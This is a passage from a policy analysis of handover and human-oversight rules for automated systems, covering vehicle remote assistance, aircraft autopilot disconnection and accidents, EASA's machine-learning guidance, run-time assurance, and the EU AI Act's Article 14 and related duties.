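A fixed staffing ratio would be easy to check but is probably the wrong rule. In the example above, one operator for every 125 cars is enough on a normal day but far too few during a power cut, and a company whose cars rarely need help would have to employ operators it didn't need. It would be more useful to limit how long a vehicle can wait for help. If no operator answered within, say, 30 seconds, the vehicle would have to clear the lane by itself where it could do so safely. An authority could test this on a track by leaving a request unanswered.

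That wouldn't be enough for a whole fleet, because hundreds of cars can't all pull over on the same few streets. Regulators could also require a company to use its own request logs to simulate a large share of its vehicles calling for help at once. The company would have to show how many would block traffic and at what point it would stop sending out more vehicles. The EU already requires vehicles to log the requests and the operators' inputs, so much of the data for this test should exist.

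## Aircraft automation that disconnects or monitors its own limits

When an autopilot can no longer fly safely, it usually switches itself off and sounds an alarm. The pilots have to take over at once, because an aeroplane can't stop and wait. The autopilot doesn't have to keep flying until somebody responds, because the pilots are supposed to be watching already. A level 3 car, by contrast, must normally keep driving for at least ten seconds after its transition demand.

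Aviation regulators have decades of experience with automation that hands control back to pilots. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is now working on a harder case, in which machine-learning software must detect that it has left the conditions its makers designed it for.

### How an autopilot has to disconnect

In the US, section 25.1329 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations covers flight guidance systems on airliners and larger business jets. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) rewrote it in a final rule, *Safety Standards for Flight Guidance Systems* (Federal Register, 2006). According to Flight International, the FAA said these systems had caused no business jet crashes, but cited four incidents involving autopilot disconnections or pilot mistakes that could easily have become accidents. EASA proposed a similar revision of the European standard, CS 25.1329.

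The text in eCFR places several requirements on disconnection:

- Each pilot must have a disconnect button on the control wheel, or its equivalent, within easy reach while flying.
- After the autopilot disconnects, each pilot must get a visual and an audible warning that is timely and distinct from every other warning in the cockpit.
- In normal conditions, disconnection may disturb the flight path only slightly. In rare or abnormal conditions, the disturbance may be large enough to injure people in the cabin, but recovering from it must not take exceptional skill, alertness or strength.
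- If a pilot pushes or pulls against the autopilot, the autopilot must not create a hazard.

The general US rule on control forces allows a maximum of 75 pounds (about 334 newtons) for a short, two-handed push or pull on the pitch control.

A 1994 accident shows why the requirement about pushing against the autopilot matters. The crew of a China Airlines Airbus A300 approaching Nagoya accidentally selected the mode for abandoning a landing. They pushed the nose down to continue the approach, but the autopilot did not disconnect and trimmed the aeroplane to climb. The aeroplane eventually stalled and crashed, killing 264 people. *SE032*, a design recommendation from the US Commercial Aviation Safety Team, therefore calls for autopilots to yield to strong manual forces. It also warns against the opposite error, in which an autopilot's internal monitor disconnects it while it is properly correcting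 a deviation.

The rule also limits how much harm a faulty autopilot can do, assuming that the pilot begins to correct the fault "within a reasonable period of time". An early circular, FAA (1965), set this delay at three seconds in normal climb, cruise and descent, and one second during low approaches. Current guidance uses the same delays for those phases of flight and measures them from when a pilot would recognise the fault, which may be some time after it began.

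Suppose a fault makes an aeroplane roll at 5 degrees a second, and a pilot recognises it after one second. In a cruise test, the test pilot waits another three seconds, so the recovery starts at a bank angle of 20 degrees. On a low approach, the wait is only one second, so the recovery starts at 10 degrees. If the loads or the deviation from the flight path would be hazardous by then, the manufacturer has to change the design, for example by limiting how fast the autopilot can move the controls.

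The delays are short because, as the FAA explained in 1965, operating procedures required at least one pilot to monitor the autopilot at all times. They would be too short for a driver who was watching a film.

The circular now in force, FAA's *Approval of Flight Guidance Systems, Including Change 2* (2014), describes one acceptable way to comply, and manufacturers may propose another. Manufacturers analyse possible failures and how serious their effects would be, then test selected failures in flight or in a simulator. A test pilot who deliberately waits three seconds before reacting can show that the aeroplane is still recoverable after that delay, but not that an ordinary crew would react that quickly.

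Boeing similarly assumed that 737 MAX pilots would start countering an unwanted nose-down command within about four seconds. In the two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, the crews were also dealing with several other alerts. The General Aviation Manufacturers Association (GAMA, 2023) later reviewed recommendations on cockpit design and certification, with pilot response time among its twelve main topics.

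### Air France 447

A handover can fail even when the pilot reacts almost immediately. On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was cruising at 35,000 feet over the Atlantic with 228 people on board when ice crystals blocked its airspeed probes. According to the 2012 final report by the BEA, France's air accident investigation bureau, the airspeed readings no longer agreed, so the autopilot disconnected at 2:10:05 and an alarm sounded. About a second later, the co-pilot who was flying announced that he had the controls.

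The aeroplane was still flyable. The captain's airspeed display was wrong for only 29 seconds, and Airbus had a procedure for unreliable airspeed that relied on setting a known nose angle and engine power. But neither co-pilot called for it. The co-pilot who was flying pulled the nose up, and the aeroplane climbed to almost 38,000 feet and lost speed. A stall warning started 46 seconds after the disconnection and sounded continuously for 54 seconds.

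In a stall, the wings meet the air at too steep an angle to produce enough lift, and the pilot has to lower the nose to recover. The crew never recognised the stall, including the captain, who had been resting and returned to the cockpit about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected. The recording ended at 2:14:28, less than four and a half minutes after the disconnection, and everyone on board died.

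The trigger was reasonable, since an autopilot shouldn't rely on airspeed data it can't trust. The alarm worked, and two qualified pilots were in their seats. The BEA found several reasons why they nevertheless struggled:

- The computers had detected the disagreement between the airspeeds, but the cockpit displays did not state it clearly. The pilots had to work out the cause from the alarm and a series of failure messages.
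- The flight controls had switched to a mode without the usual protection against stalling, so the co-pilot took over an aeroplane that was less forgiving than the one he had been monitoring.
- The stall warning stopped when the measured speed fell below 60 knots, because the software then rejected the data behind the warning as invalid. When the co-pilot later lowered the nose, the warning came back, which could have suggested that he was doing the wrong thing.
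- Neither co-pilot had trained in manual flying, or in the unreliable-airspeed procedure, at high altitude.

The first problem comes partly from how regulators specify the warning. Section 25.1329 requires it to be distinct but doesn't require it to give the cause. *Uncommanded Autopilot Disconnect*, a guide for flight crews, lists causes including failed air data, a jammed control surface and low speed, each of which needs a different response. According to the guide, a system failure normally also produces a separate message. A broader US rule on cockpit alerts, which the FAA revised in 2010, does require alerts to help the crew identify the problem and decide what to do.

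The BEA examined more than a dozen earlier cases of lost airspeed readings on similar Airbus aircraft, and those crews kept control, so the accident doesn't show that this handover usually fails. It does show that the speed with which a person takes the controls is a limited measure of a handover, because the co-pilot's performance was excellent by that measure.

### EASA's levels and domains

Conventional autopilots disconnect when they detect specific faults that engineers listed in advance. Machine-learning software can go wrong without any component failing, because an input may be unlike its training data. EASA addresses this in a concept paper on machine learning (second issue, March 2024), which guides companies preparing to seek approval and classifies systems by how much authority they have.

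| Level | What the system does | Authority of the human user |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | Helps gather or analyse information | Full |
| 1B | Helps the user choose between options | Full |
| 2A | Carries out decisions and actions under the user's direction | Full |
| 2B | Makes some decisions itself and shares tasks with the user | Partial |
| 3A | Decides and acts, while the user can override it when safety requires | Limited, after an alert |
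| 3B | Decides and acts without a user | None |

At Level 2, the user must be able to intervene in every action, so they may still notice a problem after a missed alert. At Level 3A, the user may supervise a fleet of drones and step in only when one raises an alert. Detection matters far more at this level because nobody is continuously watching each aircraft.

EASA later added a Level 0 for software that processes information but doesn't interact directly with users and has no link to decisions (EASA, 2026).

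EASA also separates two boundaries that the vehicle rules combine. The "operational domain" describes the conditions in which the whole system should work, while the "operational design domain", or ODD, describes the conditions for the machine-learning component in more detail. For a camera system that guides an aeroplane to a runway, the operational domain might be daylight approaches to paved runways in good visibility. The ODD might add limits on image brightness, the angle of the runway and glare on the lens.

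The appropriate response depends on whether a component has left its operational design domain (ODD) or the system has left its operational domain. If glare blinds the camera on a clear day, the component has left its ODD, but the system might continue with radio guidance. If the aeroplane flies into fog, the system has left its operational domain and can't perform its function. EASA then expects monitoring, alerts and procedures to keep the flight safe.

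Both boundaries have to cover combinations of conditions as well as individual limits, because a system might cope with a wet runway and with a low sun but not with the two together. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, 2026) identifies defining these domains as a remaining challenge, because EASA gives developers only limited guidance on turning assumptions about a flight into requirements for a neural network.

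### What the handover objectives measure

The concept paper contains numbered objectives, each worded as something the applicant "should" do. These are the ones most relevant to a handover:

| Objective | What EASA asks for | Is there a measurable criterion? |
|---|---|---|
| EXP-04 | "an indication of the level of confidence" in the output | No required accuracy for the confidence figure |
| EXP-05 | A check that inputs are "within the specified ODD boundaries" | Yes, but the applicant sets the boundaries |
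| EXP-06 | A check that outputs are within performance boundaries | Yes, but the applicant sets them |
| EXP-07 | A check that outputs are "within the specified operational level of confidence" | Yes, but the applicant sets the level |
| EXP-18 | Training and instructions on how to respond to the monitors | No |
| EXP-19 | Information about unsafe conditions, so that users can act "in a timely manner" | No time limit |
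| HF-31 | The ability to "diagnose the failure" and inform the user | No |
| HF-32 and HF-33 | A proposed solution, and help in carrying it out | No |

Three of the checks, EXP-05 to EXP-07, are measurable, but EASA sets no numerical thresholds for them. That is understandable for guidance that covers everything from landing cameras to air traffic control. But two applicants could meet the same objective with very different handover behaviour, unless EASA compared their thresholds during approval.

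The applicant also has to decide how to count the monitor's errors. Suppose a landing camera takes ten images a second during a two-minute approach, and the monitor wrongly rejects one good image in 1,000. Over the 1,200 images in the approach, the pilot would get more than one false alarm on average. Requiring five rejected images in a row before alerting the pilot would remove most of the brief false alarms, but it would delay a genuine alert by about half a second. It also wouldn't help much against false alarms with a persistent cause, such as a shadow on the runway.

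EXP-05 covers the range of the inputs and their distribution, meaning how often different kinds of input occur. The distribution is harder to use as a trigger. If 10% of the training images were from dusk and an airline flew 80% of its approaches at dusk, every image could still be in range. The monitor would need many flights to detect the shift, so it could prompt the company to retest the software but couldn't signal when a pilot should take over.

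Detecting even a single unfamiliar input is difficult for images and language. EASA suggests an "out of distribution" detector, which looks for inputs unlike the training data. The detector can miss some of these, so an approval test would need to include unfamiliar inputs that the detector's developers hadn't used to tune it.

The objectives on failures address the problem the Air France crew faced. Under HF-06, which covers complex and abnormal situations, a system should establish whether it has stopped working, is producing inappropriate output, or depends on unreliable information. It should then share the diagnosis, the root cause, a strategy and the likely consequences. For the A330, this might have meant a message that the airspeed was unreliable, with the nose angle and power to set. EASA also recommends short explanations when time is critical, which seems essential because a crew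 can't absorb a long diagnosis while trying to regain control.

If a spoken interface detects that it isn't interpreting the pilot's speech accurately enough, it should announce that it is suspending speech and offer another way to communicate, such as a screen. EASA says simply muting the system is not acceptable.

The applicant should record what the monitors report, along with enough of the system's inputs and outputs to reconstruct any departure from expected behaviour. An investigator could then look for cases where a monitor should have raised an alert but didn't. This is an important advantage over the recording requirements for lane-keeping cars, whose logs may not reveal such cases.

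EASA has also limited how critical to safety a machine learning function may be. Aviation standards grade software from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it would have no effect on safety. For airborne systems, EASA will initially accept nothing above C from supervised learning, which trains on labelled examples, and nothing above D from unsupervised learning, which has no labels. This limit probably protects more than any of the monitoring objectives, because it keeps the software out of functions where one missed handover could directly cause a crash.

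### Draft rules and objections to them

The concept paper is only a step towards rules. On 10 November 2025, EASA published Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, a draft set of detailed specifications that it describes as a response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The consultation was open for three months, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*.

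In comments to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA said the proposal deals with uncertain outputs, changes in performance over time and data from outside the intended domain. Organisations would have to define measurable performance indicators and detect deviations from them. Operators would need to understand the system's limits so they could intervene safely. The proposal would also ban systems from learning during operation, so a threshold that had passed its tests could change in service only if the company made a documented update.

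The notice is a general framework, and a second one is supposed to connect it to the existing rules for each part of aviation. Bailey, in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence AI Consultation*, reported that EASA planned to publish the second notice in 2026. EASA's list of recent work for the September 2026 conference includes only the first notice, so the second had apparently not appeared by then. The list also includes a proposed third issue of the concept paper, published on 3 June, which extends the guidance to Level 3. Comments closed on 12 August (EASA, 2026).

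A joint group from SAE and EUROCAE, a European standards body for aviation electronics, is also developing a technical standard for the process of certifying machine-learning products, under the numbers ARP6983 and ED-324. EASA's 2024 paper described the standard as still in development, and the agenda in EASA (2025) lists a talk by the group at a conference that August. EASA's September 2026 overview doesn't mention the standard.

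The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots' unions, objects to the direction of the framework as well as its details. It told Halldale that humans must remain the "sole decision-making authority" and warned against rules that could give AI even limited operational authority in safety-critical work. This position conflicts directly with Level 2B, where the system has partial authority. One of EASA's examples of Level 2B is a virtual co-pilot for an aeroplane with a single human pilot, so the unions have an interest in jobs as well as safety.

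The association's more specific technical objection is that an AI system at the edge of its design domain may stop giving answers, or may invent one without alerting the user. Inventing an answer is a serious form of under-deferral. EASA's monitoring objectives are meant to prevent it, but they work only if the monitor detects that the system has reached the edge of its domain. The association also considers "black box" systems unsuitable for critical uses and argues that AI should meet the same standards as any other aircraft system. EASA's cap on criticality partly addresses these concerns, at least until EASA has enough experience to relax it.

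Many aviation professionals share some of this caution. In an EASA survey published in September 2025, the average acceptance of AI was 4.4 out of 7, according to Airport Industry-News' *EASA releases research survey on AI ethics in aviation*. Agence Europe's *EASA identifies several concerns among aviation professionals regarding introduction of AI* reported that about two-thirds of respondents rejected at least one of the proposed uses. Respondents also worried about losing skills as AI took over their tasks, which matters for handovers because a pilot who rarely flies by hand is less ready to take over when the automation stops.

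Industry objects mostly to the cost. Digital Watch's *EU aviation regulator opens debate on AI oversight and safety* cited unnamed experts who expect that adapting to the framework will require significant investment. EASA's answer is to scale the evidence it requires to the risk. In its September paper, it suggested that a tool might not need qualification if somebody independently verifies all its output. Slow approvals may be a larger commercial problem. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA doesn't expect to approve any Level 2 or 3A system before 2035.

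### Switching to a simpler system

An aircraft can switch from a complex system to a simpler one that engineers can test more thoroughly, instead of handing over to a person. Engineers call this run-time assurance. ASTM International, a standards organisation, published a standard for it, F3269, for drones in 2017 and extended it to aircraft more generally in 2021.

The design has four main parts. A complex function, such as a neural network, normally controls the aircraft. A monitor checks whether the aircraft is about to leave a defined safe region. If it is, a switch disconnects the complex function, and a recovery function takes over, for example by making a drone stop and hover. The monitor, switch and recovery function need high assurance, but the complex function needs less because the other parts limit what it can do.

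Take a drone that must not cross a boundary. If it is flying towards the boundary at speed v, the monitor and switch take time t to act, and the recovery function can slow the drone at rate a, the distance it needs is:

d = v × t + v² / (2a)

A drone flying at 20 m/s, with a half-second delay before it brakes at 4 m/s², travels 10 m during the delay and 50 m while braking, so it needs 60 m to stop. If its position could be wrong by 5 m, the monitor has to act at least 65 m from the boundary. Acting at 100 m would be safer but would interrupt more flights that would have turned away in time.

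This monitor doesn't use the neural network's confidence, so the drone would still stop even if the network were completely confident and wrong. The method avoids the calibration problem, but only for hazards with a boundary that somebody can define and measure. For example, it can keep a drone inside an area but can't check whether the drone is inspecting the right building.

EASA's concept paper includes a similar arrangement. Objective SRM-02 covers extra protection for cases where the applicant can't fully explain or verify the machine-learning component. EASA suggests monitoring the output and recovering through "a traditional backup system", or letting the user switch the function off. The applicant can't use this protection to make up for a missing safety assessment.

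The monitor also has to be independent of the function it monitors. Suppose the function gives an unsafe command once every 10,000 flight hours, and the monitor misses one in 10,000 of those commands. An unsafe command would get through about once every 100 million hours. But if 1% of the unsafe commands come from a faulty sensor that also causes the monitor to miss them, one gets through about every million hours, roughly 100 times as often. For comparison, the usual target for a catastrophic failure on an airliner is no more than one in a billion flight hours. Even redundant sensors can fail together, as when ice affected all three airspeed probes on the Air France A330.

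### When the pilot doesn't respond

Section 25.1329 has no equivalent of a car's minimum risk manoeuvre. If the crew loses consciousness and nothing disconnects the autopilot, it can keep following its programmed route. In 2005, a Helios Airways Boeing 737 failed to pressurise after take-off, and lack of oxygen incapacitated the pilots. The autopilot flew the aeroplane to a holding pattern near Athens, where it circled until it ran out of fuel and crashed, killing all 121 people on board.

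Some smaller aircraft can now land themselves if the pilot becomes unable to fly. The FAA first approved one such system, Garmin's Autoland, in 2020 on the Piper M600, a single-engine turboprop. A passenger can start it with a button, or it can start itself if it determines that the pilot has stopped responding. It chooses an airport using factors such as weather, fuel and runway length, tells air traffic control and the passengers what is happening, lands, brakes to a stop and shuts down the engine. A pilot who recovers can cancel it with the autopilot disconnect button.

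Airliners have been able to land automatically for decades, but the crew normally has to choose the runway, set up the approach and configure the aeroplane. Emergency autoland has to do these tasks itself, so an approval authority needs evidence that it chooses suitable airports and correctly detects an unresponsive pilot, as well as evidence that it can land. The system could run short of fuel or time if it waits too long to take over, or override a pilot who is busy but capable if it acts too early.

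In December 2025, a King Air turboprop landed itself near Denver, in the first complete use of Autoland in a real emergency. The operator said the system had started automatically after the cabin lost pressure, and the two pilots had put on oxygen masks and chosen to leave Autoland on. The aeroplane's automated radio messages wrongly reported that the pilot was incapacitated. The mistake probably did little harm, because controllers had good reason to clear the airspace anyway, and the pilots could still have taken back control.

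## The EU AI Act gives humans power to intervene

Vehicle and aviation regulators write handover rules for one kind of machine at a time. The EU AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) covers software that screens job applicants, scores borrowers, matches faces and reads medical scans, so its rules have to be much more general. The Act requires that a person be able to step in, but no article expressly requires the software to alert that person when they should.

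The main duties apply to "high-risk" AI systems, which fall into two groups. Stand-alone systems are high-risk if their use appears in Annex III of the Act, which includes recruitment and credit scoring. AI in products is high-risk if the product needs an independent assessment before sale and the AI is either a safety component or the product itself. The Act divides the duties between the "provider", which develops the system and supplies it under its own name, and the "deployer", such as a bank or a hospital, which uses it at work. An amending law from July 2026, known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed these duties, and the first now start on 2 December 2027.

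### What Article 14 requires

Article 14, the Act's main provision on human oversight, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use (European Commission, *Article 14*, text as of 27 July 2026). Providers can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context of use.

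The people who oversee the system must be able to:

- understand its capacities and limitations and monitor it, so that they can detect anomalies, malfunctions and unexpected performance
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop the system with a button or similar procedure that brings it to "a halt in a safe state".

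Each item describes something a person can do. The provider must make these actions possible, but only "as appropriate and proportionate". The first item comes closest to a trigger, but it relies on the person to detect the anomaly. A provider could apparently satisfy the whole list without any alerts, by supplying clear information, good training material and a working stop button.

The last item does require something of the system. An insulin pump that cut off all insulin when someone pressed "stop" might not be in a safe state, so its maker would have to design a fallback. But a person triggers that fallback, which makes it an easier case than a lane-keeping car, whose fallback starts when the person fails to act.

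Article 14 arguably requires more than the list suggests, because people must be able to oversee the system "effectively". Nobody can monitor software that makes 100 decisions a second by watching its output, so effective oversight would require alerts or some other way to pick out the doubtful decisions. The argument is much weaker for software that gives a specialist 20 recommendations a day, since the specialist can examine them all.

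Recital 73, an explanatory paragraph that precedes the articles, supports the broader reading. It describes mechanisms that guide overseers on "if, when and how to intervene" as essential where appropriate. *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, attributes mechanisms like these to Article 14, which doesn't mention them. A court can use a recital to interpret an article, but a recital can't create a duty on its own. A provider that left out all alerts would therefore take a legal risk without breaking an express rule.

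### Provisions that might imply a duty to ask for help

Four other articles are relevant to handovers. The Omnibus didn't change their operative duties, so AGORA's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), an unofficial copy of the original Act, still has the current wording of Articles 9, 13 and 15.

Article 9, on risk management, is probably the best basis for an implied duty. The provider must identify foreseeable risks and reduce them through design as far as technically feasible. It must then add controls, where appropriate, for the risks that remain. If a provider found that its software gives confident but wrong answers on unfamiliar cases, and that a simple check would catch most of them, it would be hard to justify leaving the check out. But the provider could choose a different remedy, such as collecting more training data or excluding those cases from the system's intended purpose. The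 remaining risk only has to be "acceptable", and the provider is the first to judge that.

Article 9 also requires tests against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that the provider has set in advance. A maximum selective risk combined with a minimum coverage would fit this description, but so would a plain accuracy figure, which doesn't measure whether the system withholds the answers it should.

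Article 13 requires the instructions for use to state the system's purpose, its accuracy, the circumstances that could reduce that accuracy or create risks, and the oversight measures. The instructions therefore describe much of the boundary, but the deployer still has to notice when a case falls outside it. If lane-keeping cars had only a rule like this, a manual could warn that the system works badly without lane markings and leave the driver to notice where the markings end.

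Under Article 15, a high-risk system must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies. The provider may achieve this with redundancy, including "backup or fail-safe plans". Recital 75 gives the example of a system that safely interrupts its operation when it meets certain anomalies or leaves predetermined boundaries. This is the Act's clearest description of a system that responds to its own limits. But both passages use "may", so neither requires such a mechanism, and a system can abstain in this way without passing the case to anyone.

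The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If a deployer has reason to consider that the system may present a risk even when used as instructed, it must suspend the system and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities. The duty to suspend applies to the whole system, so a bank might have to switch off scoring software that it discovered discriminated against women, but it would have no similar duty to withhold a single doubtful score.

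The Act's express wording therefore gives people the power to intervene but doesn't require systems to alert a human when they need help. For some systems, though, a provider probably can't satisfy Articles 9 and 14 without such alerts. The provider has to work this out from general principles, and a regulator would have to win the argument case by case.

### Two people must confirm a match

The Act's most specific oversight rule, Article 14(5), covers remote biometric identification, which typically means comparing the faces of people at a distance with a database. The deployer may not act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule doesn't cover systems that only confirm that someone is who they claim to be, such as face unlock on a phone.

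The word "separately" matters because a second reviewer who copies the first catches fewer mistakes. Suppose each reviewer wrongly confirms 10% of the false matches they see. If their mistakes are independent, both will confirm only 1%. If the second reviewer can see the first one's answer and copies it half the time, both will confirm 5.5% (0.1 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1)). Requiring two confirmations also means rejecting more true matches. If each reviewer wrongly rejects 5% of true matches, two independent reviewers will together reject almost 10%.

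This is a duty to review every match rather than a duty to hand over. It still settles two points that the rest of Article 14 leaves open: at least two people must confirm a match, and the deployer can't act until they do. If a reviewer doesn't respond, the result is a delay rather than a wrongful accusation. The rule sets no time limit. Under recital 73, one of the two people can be the person operating the system. The recital also suggests that automatically recording the separate checks in the system's logs could be enough.

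The two-person check doesn't apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law treats it as disproportionate. Police and border agencies are presumably among the main users of this technology, so national laws could remove the rule from much of the area where it matters most. Even then, Article 26 generally requires police searching recorded footage for a particular suspect to seek authorisation from a judge or an administrative authority within 48 hours. They also may not take a decision with adverse legal effects on someone based solely on the software's output, though one officer's review might be enough to meet that condition.

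### The checklist applied to credit scoring

Suppose a lender uses software to score 10,000 loan applications a month. The provider trained the software on data from long-term residents, but 300 of the applicants recently moved to the country and have no credit history there. The software still gives each of them a score. The table applies the six parts of a handover rule to this system.

| Part | What the Act provides | What is missing |
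|---|---|---|
| Boundary | Instructions that state the purpose and known limitations, which the lender must follow | A duty on the software to check whether an applicant falls within them |
| Trigger | Nothing explicit | Any event or confidence level at which the software must withhold a score |
| Notice | Information that helps staff interpret the score | An alert, and a time by which it must arrive |
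| Receiver | Staff with competence, training, authority and support | A limit on workload, or a minimum number of staff |
| Fallback | A way to stop the software safely; backup plans are optional | A rule for applications that nobody reviews |
| Test | The provider's own tests, against thresholds it chooses | An outside test of whether the software hands over the right cases |

The Act covers the receiver and the boundary most fully and the trigger and the notice least. The missing trigger also affects the receiver. If one loan officer works 160 hours a month and has to review all 10,000 applications, each gets about 58 seconds. If the software passed on only the 300 unfamiliar ones, each could get 32 minutes. An officer with all the competence and authority that Article 26 requires might still be unable to do much in 58 seconds. Article 26 also preserves the lender's freedom to organise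 its own resources, so an authority would struggle to derive a staffing level from it.

If a queue builds up, the lender could leave the applications pending, refuse them automatically or accept the software's scores. Article 14 sets a default for biometric matches but not for these applications. A long wait may amount to a refusal for an applicant who needs the money urgently.

Another EU law, the General Data Protection Regulation, fills part of the gap. Under it, applicants who receive a fully automated refusal can generally ask for a human to intervene. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if the lender relies on it heavily. But the right applies only after the decision, and it helps only applicants who know about it and use it.

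A lender must also assess the system's impact on fundamental rights before using it, including how the lender will carry out human oversight and what it will do if a risk materialises. This assessment would be a natural place to record a queue policy. The European Commission has consulted on a draft template for these assessments (*Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*). Banks can meet Article 26's separate requirement to monitor the system by following the governance rules in financial services law.

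The provider of credit-scoring software checks its own compliance, and no independent body has to examine the software before it goes on the market. Authorities can investigate later. Under the lane-keeping regulation, by contrast, an approval authority tests the car.

### Medical devices

How the Act applies to a product depends on which section of its Annex I lists the law governing that product. Medical device law is in Section A, so the Act applies directly to medical devices, alongside that law. In the EU, most software that informs a diagnosis needs assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation that checks products before sale. A retinal scanner like IDx-DR would therefore normally count as high-risk.

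The device's maker would not need a separate approval, because under Article 43 the notified body checks the Act's requirements, including Article 14, as part of the ordinary medical device assessment. The "insufficient quality" output would be good evidence that the maker had dealt with a foreseeable risk. But like the FDA's special controls, the Act sets no maximum for the share of patients who get no result.

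Article 14 is an awkward fit for software like IDx-DR. A novice operator can repeat the photographs or refer a patient anyway, but can't really judge whether to override the result. An eye specialist could, but sending every scan to one would defeat the purpose of the product. The phrase "as appropriate and proportionate" presumably allows a more limited form of oversight here. In that case, safety depends more on the software's own checks, which is another reason to interpret Article 9 as requiring handover.

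The Omnibus may also reduce the requirements for medical devices. European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law, adds Article 2(13). This allows the Commission to limit requirements in Articles 9 to 15, including Article 14 on human oversight, where the law on a Section A product already gives equal or better protection. The Commission must specify these cases by 2 August 2027, and the limits may not lower the overall level of protection. If the Commission decided that medical device law already covered human oversight for some products, their makers might no longer have to meet parts of Article 14 separately.

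### Why cars and aircraft are mostly outside the Act

Section B of Annex I lists the laws on vehicle approval and civil aviation. Article 2(2) exempts high-risk AI in products covered by these laws from nearly all of the Act, including Articles 9 to 15 and 26. The provisions that still apply are mainly the classification rule, a framework for real-world testing and amendments to the sector laws. A driver therefore couldn't complain that a lane-keeping car breached Article 14.

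The amendments apply the Act's high-risk requirements indirectly, by requiring the Commission to take them into account when it writes new technical rules for vehicles or aircraft that involve AI safety components. The Omnibus extended this instruction to parts of the aviation law that lawmakers found it had missed. According to the Omnibus's recitals, the arrangement should respect the technical features of aviation and leave the existing approval and enforcement bodies in place. EASA's draft specifications are an early example of how this can work in practice.

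The Commission has to take Article 14 into account but does not have to copy it, so it could decide that existing rules on pilots already achieve the same aim. This loses little, if anything, for handovers, because UN Regulation No. 157 already specifies all six parts of a handover. A manufacturer that satisfied only Article 14 could leave out most of them.

The Omnibus also moved machinery, such as industrial robots, from Section A to Section B, but gave the Commission a firmer instruction. The Commission must add health and safety requirements to the machinery law that "reflect" the Act's high-risk requirements, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. In December 2025 the Commission had proposed the same move for medical devices, in a separate reform of medical device law, but the Omnibus left them in Section A.

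### Draft standards and guidelines

To learn what "effectively overseen" means in practice, a provider will look to harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Once the Commission has published a reference to a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a provider that follows it is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. A provider may use another method, but must then show that it meets those requirements.

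The standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, is still a draft. DIN, the German standards body, published it on 7 August 2026 and took comments until 7 October, according to its *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). The standard is meant mainly for providers and isn't specific to any sector. VDE, a German engineering association, had expected the oversight methods to appear in EN 18229-1 when it wrote *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* in February 2026.

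The draft's contents list covers several of the problems that arise with cars and aircraft. It divides oversight measures into retrospective review, intervention triggered by an alert, and continuous monitoring. Only intervention triggered by an alert is a handover as the lane-keeping rules define it, and the division suggests that a provider could sometimes choose another measure instead. DIN also lists clauses on the "reaction timeframe", on overload, on cases where it is technically impossible for a person to intervene in real time, and on the transition to a safe state. The clauses on biometric identification cover keeping reviewers independent of each other and technically preventing the system from releasing unreviewed matches.

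One heading refers to "testing for automation bias", which would test the people or how the design affects them. No heading refers to testing whether the system raises alerts on the right cases, although the clause on alerts may include such a test. A standard for every sector seems unlikely to set a fixed number of seconds, since ten seconds might suit motorway driving but not a mortgage decision. More plausibly, each provider will have to choose and justify a reaction time.

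It is also unclear what would count as a pass. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues that it remains difficult to define when oversight is effective, when overseers recognise automation bias, or when they understand a system's limitations well enough, and that testing for these things is likely to be complex. A person's awareness of their own bias, for example, has no obvious unit of measurement and is harder to test than whether a stop button works.

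Related standards are at different stages:

- Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) reports that the first harmonised standard under the Act, EN 18286, reached the Official Journal in October 2026. It covers quality management.
- The risk management standard, prEN 18228, which corresponds to Article 9, was a draft in May 2026, according to SIST's *AI Risk Management* (2026).
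- An international document, ISO/IEC 42105, offers guidance on human oversight. Comments on its draft closed in February 2026, according to DIN's *Information technology* (2025).

Much of the law's practical content will therefore come from technical committees. The draft standard on oversight costs about €105, which makes the work harder for outsiders to follow. In November 2026, EU Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho asked the Commission to be more transparent about how AI standards are developed, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

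The Commission also has to write guidelines on the high-risk requirements in Articles 8 to 15, and the Omnibus added the deployers' duties in Article 26 to their scope. The Act sets no deadline for these, though guidelines on combining the Act with the laws on Section A products are due by 1 August 2027. National authorities can issue their own advice. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has published a *Human oversight guideline* based on the Act's 2024 text. Guidelines could usefully explain when oversight can't be effective without an alert, but they couldn't add a fixed trigger or a compulsory test that the Act doesn't contain.

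### When the duties start

The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the duties for stand-alone systems would have begun to apply. Lawmakers said they delayed the duties mainly because the standards were late, and so were the national bodies that would assess and supervise the systems.

| Type of high-risk system | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone uses in Annex III, such as credit scoring and biometric identification | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
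| AI in products under Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The second date won't bring Article 14 into force for cars and aircraft, because Article 2(2) still excludes them.

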